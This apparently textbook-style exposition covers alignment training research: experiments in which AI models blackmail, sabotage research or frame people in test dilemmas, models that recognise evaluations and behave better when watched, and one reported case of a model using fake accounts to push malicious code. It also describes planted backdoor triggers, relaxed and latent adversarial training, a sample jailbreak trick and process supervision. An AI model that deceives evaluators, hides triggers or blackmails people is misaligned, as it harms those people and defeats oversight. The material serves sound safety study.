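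Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then generated tens of thousands of similar situations, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to misbehave.

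This reduced the rate only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right action in a situation much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about an AI's role and act openly within the rules, and removed the instruction before training. The AI still declined to misbehave, but it now usually explained the ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the opportunity, as it often had before. Training on the best set of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

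The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. These conversations did not resemble the tests, since they gave the AI no opportunity to misbehave for its own ends.

| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| AI declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
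| AI declines and gives reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two sets of data look equally good on the three tests. But the model trained on advice did best overall in a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. They consider this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

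The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these artificial dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from the training cases it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

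### When the model recognizes a test

Training on artificial dilemmas may also teach a model to recognise them. The cases tend to share features, such as an imminent shutdown and easily found compromising information. A model that behaves well only when it notices such features earns full reward in training and passes every test that contains them.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Anthropic and two outside evaluators found the model much better than its predecessors at recognizing tests. The model also seemed to use this ability to behave better during tests. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan argued that training on cases resembling alignment tests was a probable cause. If they are right, the training gave the model a way to tell tests from real use.

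The problem also appeared outside Anthropic, in a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this substantially reduced scheming, but some covert actions persisted. Part of the improvement came from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

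A simple calculation shows how much recognition could distort a test score. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a share b of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

(1 − r) · b

Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves 25% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time whether or not it is being tested gets the same score. After release, the first model could misbehave 25 times as often as the second.

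Recognition rates this high do occur. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes testing in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model that considers this possibility may still act as it otherwise would, so r cannot simply be set to 96%.

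Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test affects what a model does. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during audits, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and nobody can correct the test scores for awareness without that information.

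Models may also recognize tests without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, describes internal evidence that an earlier Mythos model recognized tests and adjusted its behaviour while its written reasoning showed no sign of this. It also reports that Apollo Research, after seeing how often early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests, doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

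### When a model thinks the situation isn't real

A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is artificial. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people uninvolved in the exercise. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

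Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its claim that nobody was real therefore does not fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

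A bad result in a test is more informative than a good one, because a model might behave well when it recognizes the test, while bad behaviour is hard to dismiss by saying the model thought nothing was at stake. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Their disagreement is close to the question of whether training removes a harmful goal or narrows it.

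More audits may not settle whether punishment has removed the goal. In a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research points out that the audits Anthropic cited had failed to catch a deliberately misaligned model of similar ability. Redwood also argues that good alignment and good assessment may be linked. If Mythos Preview did end its training misaligned, the assessments would probably be less reliable than they otherwise appear.

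### When training does generalize

Training against bad behaviour sometimes has broad effects, and the clearest example is the advice data of Kutasov and colleagues. The conversations contained no tools, no threat of shutdown and no opportunity for the AI to gain anything, so the model could hardly have learned from them to recognize the particular dilemmas in the tests. Training on them still improved its behaviour in those dilemmas.

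The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to follow the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate on the tests fell only from 22% to 19%, so adding conversations about ethics was not enough to produce the broad effect.

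Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training rather than to anything that rewarded it. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. They think that when the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on how AIs behave in the text it had learned from, including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on adopting the character of Claude, which it did not always do.

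The researchers therefore tried to change the model's expectations about AIs directly. Before the usual training on conversations, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar temptations. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In other comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

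The models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to do better on open questions about values and on the blackmail test, though a model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it. Some separation between reciting and acting remained, since models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

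Later training could also have undone the improvement. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution, and then trained all four for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. The benefits of the constitution training persisted, and the two kinds of training together produced a better model than reinforcement learning alone.

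More varied reinforcement learning also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chats with harmful requests and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the dilemmas improved somewhat faster than with the plain chats. The added text may have made the model less likely to learn good behaviour only for chats.

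Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer more direct evidence that earlier training affects how later training generalizes. They trained models on documents about a written specification of the values the models should have, then trained them on the same examples of good behaviour. Two models could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents had described.

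Earlier training may therefore also affect whether a penalty removes a harmful goal or narrows it. If that training made a coherent set of good values easy to adopt, the same penalty may lead the model to adopt those values instead of a narrower version of the harmful goal.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that these methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in environments that encourage it. They also cannot rule out harmful actions in situations that their tests and audits do not cover. A year after the blackmail findings, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four further kinds of failure by frontier models in high-stakes test scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

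## Relaxed adversarial training and failures that cannot be staged

Adversarial training works only on failures that the adversary can bring about. Some situations are easy for a model to recognize but impossible or too dangerous to create in training. If a model misbehaves only in such situations, no search for bad inputs will reveal the problem.

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave badly. An overseer then uses what it knows about the model to judge whether it would.

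### Conditions that are easier to check than to create

The standard example comes from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, published as part of a public factoring challenge. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two factors of RSA-2048, which it can check with a single multiplication. An adversary who understood the model perfectly would know which input would make it misbehave, but could not write that input without factoring the number. After release, the model would behave well until somebody published the factors, and then anyone could make it misbehave by including them in a prompt.

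As of 5 December 2026, no government, company or research team had announced factoring RSA-2048, according to 路老闆 (2026), in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* ("Has RSA-2048 been broken?"). The largest publicly factored number from the RSA challenge has 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September with Claude and idle graphics processors. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method. A quantum computer could do it much faster. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) estimates that this would take under a million noisy qubits, down from 20 million in his 2019 estimate, but nobody has built a machine of that size.

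The failures an adversary can stage also depend on who the adversary is. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The Financial Times reported, from anonymous sources, that RSA is not one of the affected algorithms. Still, a laboratory that privately held the solution to a puzzle could use it to test its own models before other developers could test theirs.

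Evan Hubinger developed Christiano's proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He points out that RSA-2048 is one of many possible triggers, since any condition works if checking it is easier than producing an input that meets it. One of his examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 an adversary could at least be sure that RSA-2048 had factors, but nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed.

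The mathematician Levent Alpöge posted such a proof on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Anthropic's Claude, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported. A model from 2019 that misbehaved only when shown this proof would have passed seven years of adversarial testing, and its trigger would now be on a public website.

How easily the model could be caught depends on the exact form of the trigger. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, probably far more than a model could take in at once, so a model triggered by the proof itself might have to run the checker. A model triggered by news of the proof would be much easier to catch, because an adversary could have written a fake news report at any time.

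More ordinary conditions may be more likely in practice. Hubinger mentions the date, which a model trained on a lot of web text could use to tell training from release. An adversary can type "2030" into a prompt but cannot supply the news and software of a year that hasn't happened, so a model that checks more than the date might not be fooled. Other situations are possible but too dangerous to create, such as one where an untrusted model has a real opportunity to take over a company's servers.

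In all these situations, p, the share of distinguishing cases, stays at zero. The risk estimate m/(m + n + 1) doesn't help either, because no trial contains the condition.

### What the adversary may describe

Hubinger calls a description of possible inputs a pseudo-input. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a pseudo-input, because it is true or false of any given input and picks out a set of inputs without supplying one. Christiano set two requirements for the pseudo-inputs that an adversary may use:

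- It must still be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
- If the model would behave unacceptably on one of them, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

The two requirements conflict. Allowing more descriptions makes the adversary's search easier, but some descriptions are unfair. Hubinger gives the example of describing a range of inputs as those that would make the model want to kill everyone. Every model fails on those inputs by definition, so penalizing a model for them would not favour good models over bad ones. "An input that contains X" is fair because a model can behave well whatever X is.

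The overseer also judges less than a normal grader, because it only has to predict whether the model's behaviour would be acceptable, not whether the model would do its task well. Christiano says the standard of acceptability has to be strict enough that people could be happy with a model that always met it and earned a high reward on average, but modest enough that always meeting it would not make training much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Judging only acceptability helps because the overseer may be able to tell that a model would try to seize the servers without being able to tell how.

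### A penalty for predicted misbehaviour

Hubinger starts with a setup in which an amplified version of the model plays both roles. Amplifying a model means combining it with extra resources so that the combination is more capable than the model alone, for example by letting a person consult many copies of it. The developers ask the amplified model for a pseudo-input on which the original model is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable. They then ask it whether the original model would be unacceptable on that pseudo-input, and penalize the original model if the answer is yes.

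A yes-or-no answer treats a far-fetched situation like a common one. Hubinger therefore replaced it with the product of two probabilities:

L = P(α) · P(C | α)

Here P(α) is the probability that an input the model receives after release fits the description α, and P(C | α) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. The overseer estimates both, and the adversary searches for the description that maximizes their product. The following figures are invented.

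| Description α | P(α), per use | P(C given α) | Penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 9 in 100 million |
| The user wants help with a tax return | 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| The model misbehaves on the input | About 9 in 100 million | 1 | About 9 in 100 million |

Even a risk of 9 in 100 million per use would lead to an average of nine incidents over 100 million independent uses, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.9%.

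The penalty is the probability that the described situation arises and the model then misbehaves. It can't exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving, and it equals that total only if the description covers every case in which the model would misbehave. If a model has two unrelated triggers and the adversary describes only one, the penalty leaves out the other.

The last row of the table covers everything, but it doesn't help the overseer, who still has to solve the original problem of estimating how often the model misbehaves. Hubinger gives two reasons for using an adversary anyway. Developers can require descriptions in a form that the overseer can check easily, and they can train the adversary by rewarding it for descriptions that raise the overseer's estimate of the risk.

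The penalty can separate two goals even if no distinguishing case ever occurs in training. Suppose the developers subtract λ times the penalty from the reward, and a model with the intended goal has a penalty of zero. The reward gap becomes

D = p · s + λ · L

In the earlier mixture model with two policies, the intended goal took a time of about 54/D to go from 50% to 99%. If p is zero, L is 9 in 100 million and λ is 1, that is about 600 million units of time. Raising λ to a million shortens it to about 600. Hubinger did not do this calculation, but it suggests that a penalty for rare disasters needs a very large weight to have any effect before training ends.

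A large weight also magnifies the overseer's mistakes by the same factor. If the overseer wrongly gave a penalty of 10 in 100 million to a model with the intended goal, the gap would become negative and training would favour the harmful goal.

### Using a model to oversee itself

Because the overseer is an amplified version of the model in training, a bad model might produce a bad overseer. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He thinks people will probably have to be part of the overseer, at least at first. Developers could also build the overseer from an older copy of the model that they already trust.

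His procedure assumes that a model needs at least r training steps beyond a trusted copy before it can fool an overseer built from that copy. The developers train for r − 1 steps, use the trusted copy to examine the versions in between, and return to the last version before any unacceptable behaviour began. If the behaviour persists once it starts, they can find that version by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 steps. But if they overestimate r, a version that can fool the overseer gets through.

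A completely trustworthy overseer would still have to turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one, which Hubinger calls the oversight problem. He divides it into four requirements, where ε is the highest risk of unacceptable behaviour after release that the developers will tolerate:

- Whenever the overseer estimates a risk below ε, the true risk is below ε.
- For every model with a risk above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
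- The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident has a risk below ε.

The overseer has to make its estimates without sampling from the situation described. Hubinger thinks this may be manageable. A condition the model can't detect doesn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer only has to consider conditions the model can detect. The amplified model should have information about all of these, because it has all the information the model has.

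Hubinger considers the last requirement the most critical. When an overseer is uncertain by default, the adversary only has to raise a plausible doubt to get a bad model rejected, but good models also become harder to accept. A good model has to be transparent enough for the overseer to become confident about its behaviour in situations nobody has observed, and good behaviour in training cannot provide that confidence. Hubinger thinks his approach has little chance of working if no method can make a capable model this transparent.

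One of his suggestions is to build models with separate parts for world knowledge, planning and the objective, so that the overseer could inspect the objective directly. This assumes that a capable model can be divided this way without losing much of its ability. A network might also plan in a way that does not fit these parts.

### Changing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training is a form of relaxed adversarial training that researchers have run. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes on numbers called activations. If a model misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, some pattern in its activations presumably represents their presence. An adversary that can change the activations can produce that pattern without the factors, while the model processes a harmless prompt. Training can then penalize what the model does next.

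Let f be the part of the network up to a chosen layer, and g the rest. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is nearly the formula of Mądry and colleagues for ordinary adversarial training. L is again the loss, but the adversary adds its change δ to the activations f(x) instead of to the input x. The bound b limits the size of the change and serves the same purpose as Christiano's requirement that a model can reasonably avoid failing. Without this bound, an adversary could make any model produce harmful text by overwriting the activations near the output.

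In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method removes planted triggers without giving the adversary any information about them. They trained networks on data that planted eight triggers in each, then trained them further on data without the triggers while an adversary attacked either the inputs or the activations. For text, the input attacks changed the numbers that represent each word, because words cannot change by small amounts. A third group of networks received random changes to the activations, to check whether the adversary made any difference.

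| Task | Network | Planted triggers | Attacks on activations, compared with attacks on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images | ResNet-50 | Four image patches | 68% greater improvement |
| Recognizing images | ResNet-50 | Four natural features | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Detecting injuries in text | DeBERTa-v3-large | Eight mislabelled examples | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Writing text | Llama-2-7b-chat | Eight keywords | Better with one dataset, worse with another |

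The percentages refer to the area under a curve of the best available trade-offs between ordinary performance and resistance to the triggers. Except for the image patches, the differences were small or inconsistent. For images, attacking the activations also gave a 68% greater improvement against 18 kinds of attack that the networks had not trained on. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the image network less resistant to these attacks.

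The injury task used the Redwood data that Ziegler and colleagues had collected for their classifier. Attacking the activations gave a 1.1% advantage on the deceptive examples written by Redwood's contractors.

With certain settings, further training strengthened the language model's response to its trigger, even though the trigger never appeared in that training. This happened with attacks on the inputs, attacks on the activations and random changes. Casper and colleagues could see it because they had planted the triggers and could test them, but a developer who did not know the trigger would not have noticed.

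### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

The adversary in these experiments was optimized only to make the network's answers worse. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead paired each prompt with a good answer and a bad one. An adversary then searched for a change to the activations that made that particular bad answer more likely, and the researchers trained the model to give the good answer despite the change.

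Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five language models with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that depend on a trigger. Each model had learned through human-feedback training to give helpful but harmful answers when a certain keyword appeared. The researchers trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without an adversary that changed the activations in four layers. They did not use the keywords, and they took their harmful examples from a separate dataset rather than from the models' triggered answers.

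A separate model, trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results. Higher scores are safer.

| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | Ordinary training, with trigger | Latent adversarial training, with trigger | Latent adversarial training, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
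| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

Ordinary training barely weakened the backdoor in one model, partly weakened it in three, and strengthened it in the fifth, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata. Adding the adversary greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in all five models and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary training.

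The two right-hand columns, however, show that every model still scored lower with its trigger than without it, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice. This suggests that the training did not fully remove the models' response to their triggers. An odd word in the prompt might lower the score slightly by itself, but probably not by that much. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried training with another team's rough reconstructions of the triggers, but this raised the ILoveAppleJuice score only to 0.69.

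Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem described in *Sleeper Agents*, that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. Their results are the best evidence so far that training can act on a failure whose trigger nobody has found. But all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and every backdoor was planted deliberately. They write that the results support but do not confirm the idea that the method removes the parts of a network that cause bad behaviour.

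In another experiment, they trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then tried to restore it by training repeatedly on just two examples. This recovered on average about 75% of the lost performance in models that had forgotten without the adversary, and about 60% in models trained with it. The adversary made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still there. A harmful goal may not behave like factual knowledge, but the result is a reason not to treat good behaviour after training as proof that the goal has been removed.

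The method also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. This worked 49% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B model, 14% on a version with ordinary refusal training, and 7% on a version also trained against changes to its word representations and activations. Sheshadri and colleagues still got past the last version with simple tricks, such as posing as a student who had heard about Molotov cocktails in a history lesson and asking how people make them.

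### What the trainer has to know

The trainers did not need to know the trigger in either set of experiments. Whether they need to know the bad behaviour depends on the adversary. Casper and colleagues used one that needs only examples of good behaviour, because it tries to move the model away from that behaviour in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues used one that also needs examples of bad behaviour, although these can be quite rough.

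Adversarial training seems to work much better when the adversary targets a known bad behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries on jailbreaks, training with the untargeted one worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. But a developer can use the targeted version only against harms that somebody has thought to illustrate. It is easy to write examples of an agent copying itself to an outside server or lying to its supervisor. It would have been harder to ask for an agent that runs past the coin to the end wall, because its developers might never have considered that goal.

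The experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues also tested single answers, changing the model's activations while it read a prompt and then grading what it wrote. An agent with a harmful goal might need hundreds of steps to do any harm, and each step might look acceptable by itself. In that case, a single bad answer would be a poor target for the adversary.

### Internal states that no input would produce

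The adversary may create activations that would never occur in use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some internal states do not correspond to any real input, and see this as part of the method's strength because the adversary can reach failures for which nobody has an input. But training may also penalize a good model for something it would never do. For instance, a well-behaved model might be able to predict what a criminal would do next, and the adversary could turn that prediction into the model's own plan. Training against this might damage the model's useful ability to make such predictions.

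The damage seems limited so far. The backdoor experiments showed a small loss, and the Llama 3 model's score on the general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3% after the jailbreak training. These tests might not reveal the loss of a narrower skill, such as predicting criminals.

The opposite error could be more serious. A real trigger might change the activations by more than the bound allows, or in layers that the adversary did not attack. Casper and colleagues found that their results depended on the choice of layer, and that there was no principled way to choose the bound. They chose the layer partly by comparing how well the resulting networks resisted attacks. A developer with an unknown trigger could make the same comparison only with known attacks or planted triggers, and the best layer for those might not be the best for the unknown one.

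A model might also detect its trigger in such a complicated way that no small change to the activations imitates the trigger. Ordinary training doesn't obviously reward a model for hiding its trigger like this, but latent adversarial training might. The model avoids the penalty once the adversary can no longer set off the bad behaviour, whether the behaviour is gone or only harder to trigger. This would be another case of narrowing, in which neither the adversary nor the ordinary training data can trigger the bad behaviour that remains.

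Developers would do best to start relaxed adversarial training early. A model that is just beginning to behave differently in training and after release might have a simple detector connected to a simple switch, which the adversary could find. Later, the same behaviour might be spread across the network and harder to find.

Changes to a model's internal state that have a known meaning would reduce the risk of training on unrealistic states. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 while inhibiting its internal representations of being tested. This intervention can be roughly described as "the model does not think this is a test", which makes it closer to a pseudo-input than an arbitrary set of numbers is. However, Anthropic used it for testing, not training, and the usefulness of such a change depends on how well researchers understand what the representation means.

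### Trusting predictions of unseen behaviour

Hubinger's original scheme, in which the adversary describes situations in words, has a different weakness. The situations can be perfectly realistic, but the overseer never sees the model act in them. The training therefore relies on a prediction of what the model would do, and is only as good as that prediction.

Suppose the developers train a second model to predict everything the first would do if it controlled a power station. A classifier checks the predicted sequence of actions for signs of a harmful goal. If it finds any, the developers penalize the first model and repeat the process. They never have to put the first model in charge of a real power station. But if the predictor omits the incriminating actions, the classifier finds nothing wrong, and training rewards the first model for a predicted record that looks good.

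The developers therefore need a reliable reporter, a part of the system that truthfully reports what the model would do. Getting one is an instance of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about something people cannot check for themselves. This objection implies that developers must solve that problem before relaxed adversarial training can work.

The difficulty has the same structure as goal misgeneralization. A predictor that reports what the model would do can earn the same reward as one that reports what the overseer would find acceptable, wherever people check the reports. Their reports differ in situations that nobody can stage, which are the ones where the developers need the predictor. The system that judges computer code in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has the same problem.

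Latent adversarial training largely avoids this objection, because the model produces an answer after the adversary has changed its activations, and the overseer can read it. However, nobody knows whether the changed activations correspond to a real situation. A description in words gives a realistic situation, but the behaviour is a guess. The methods have complementary strengths, which is a reason to use both, although no experiment described here has combined them.

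Some predictions become testable later. Since November 2026, for example, anyone has been able to show an old model the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and compare its response with what an overseer would have predicted in 2019. Developers could record such predictions systematically and score them as new situations become possible to stage. A good score would be some evidence that the overseer can be trusted, but it would not cover situations that remain too dangerous to stage.

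Hubinger also considered ways of relying less on predictions. One is to use a model only on inputs to which it assigns a high probability of appearing in training. If this works, the model rarely receives unfamiliar inputs, but it is also useless for new tasks. Another is to train several models and act only when they all agree, so that a single good model can block a bad action. If each of three models independently had a 10% chance of being bad, the chance that all three were bad would be 0.1%. But models trained in the same way tend to have the same faults. For example, agents trained on the usual CoinRun levels would probably all run past the coin.

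Better tools for reading a model's internal workings would help with all of this, because they could show an overseer what a model would do and show a developer what a change to the activations means. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to give a complete account of how a model works, and is turning to safety research that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can be worth having even if it catches only some bad behaviour, whereas Hubinger's overseer would have to be confident, before release, that a model will behave acceptably in situations where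 nobody has seen it act.

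## Grading the steps as well as the result

Adversarial training and varied environments put a system in new situations, where a harmful goal may earn less reward than the intended one. Developers can also keep the situations the same and change what the overseer grades. The overseer grades only the final result in outcome supervision, and the steps that lead to it in process supervision.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines both in terms of reinforcement learning. Suppose an attempt at a task has H steps, and step h deserves the reward r_h. Process supervision gives the training algorithm every r_h, while outcome supervision gives it only the total,

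r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H

If the three steps of one attempt deserve rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and those of another deserve 1, 1 and 0, outcome supervision gives both attempts a total of 2. Process supervision also shows which step was bad, even if the agent recovered from it and reached the right answer.

### Solutions, actions and written reasoning

The steps of a solution are the lines of a proof, calculation or program. They are part of what the user receives, and a reader can check them without knowing how the model came up with them.

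An agent's steps can also be actions in the world, such as sending an email or running a command. An overseer who grades an action before seeing its effects has to predict them.

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who grades this text is trying to grade the model's thinking. However, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) caution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that most of the reasoning happens in the network's activations and that the text may not represent it.

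The early experiments on process supervision used school mathematics problems, where the solution and the written reasoning are usually the same text. Their results may not carry over to an agent whose reasoning is separate from its actions.

### What step grading can separate

In the earlier example of the list-sorting program, an overseer who reads the code can mark down a model that has stored the answers to the tests.

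How well it works depends on the overseer's accuracy. Suppose the overseer spots stored answers with probability q, wrongly flags a genuine program with probability f, and deducts s points for each flag. The reward gap in favour of the genuine program is then

D = (q − f) · s

If the overseer catches 60% of stored answers, wrongly flags 5% of genuine programs and deducts one point, D is 0.55. In the mixture model with two policies, the intended goal's weight would rise from 50% to 99% in about 98 units of time, whereas with the tests alone it would stay at 50%. If the programs are so long that the overseer is guessing, q and f are about equal and D is close to zero. If the stored answers look neater than the genuine program, f may exceed q, and training then favours the stored answers.

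Step grading would also help with the mouse that picks up the cheese on its way to the corner, since an overseer who grades each move could mark down the moves it makes to get the cheese.

Step grading does not help in CoinRun. In every training level, an agent that wants the coin makes the same moves as an agent that wants to reach the end, so an overseer who graded every move would give both the same grades.

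### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate worked solutions that people had written, which is a form of process supervision because the examples show every step.

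They also trained two kinds of grader, which are models that score solutions. One learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The other learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a grader.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
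|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Final-answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Final-answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reward from the final-answer grader | Final-answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |

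The first two systems got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, but the one that learned only from final answers made many more mistakes in the steps leading to correct answers. In one case, it calculated the correct number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The best earlier system had a wrong step in 14.0% of its correct answers.

The lowest rate, 3.4%, came from a system whose grader had learned only from final answers. The grader's judgements agreed with people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics, but in other tasks bad behaviour can improve the result,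 as when an assistant manipulates users into giving it higher ratings.

The figures for wrong steps are noisy. Two people checked each of 200 correct answers per system, and they often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if only the errors that both marked were counted, and rise to 22.8% if every error that either marked were counted. So the general pattern across the systems is more reliable than any single figure.

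Uesato and colleagues also tested the models on algebra problems from a different collection. Every model got 60% to 70% of these wrong, with no clear difference between the kinds of supervision, even though step supervision had improved the reasoning on familiar problems.

### A better grader

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection. A grader based on GPT-4 learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. A single bad step can therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%, but if one of them falls to 10%, the score falls to about 6%.

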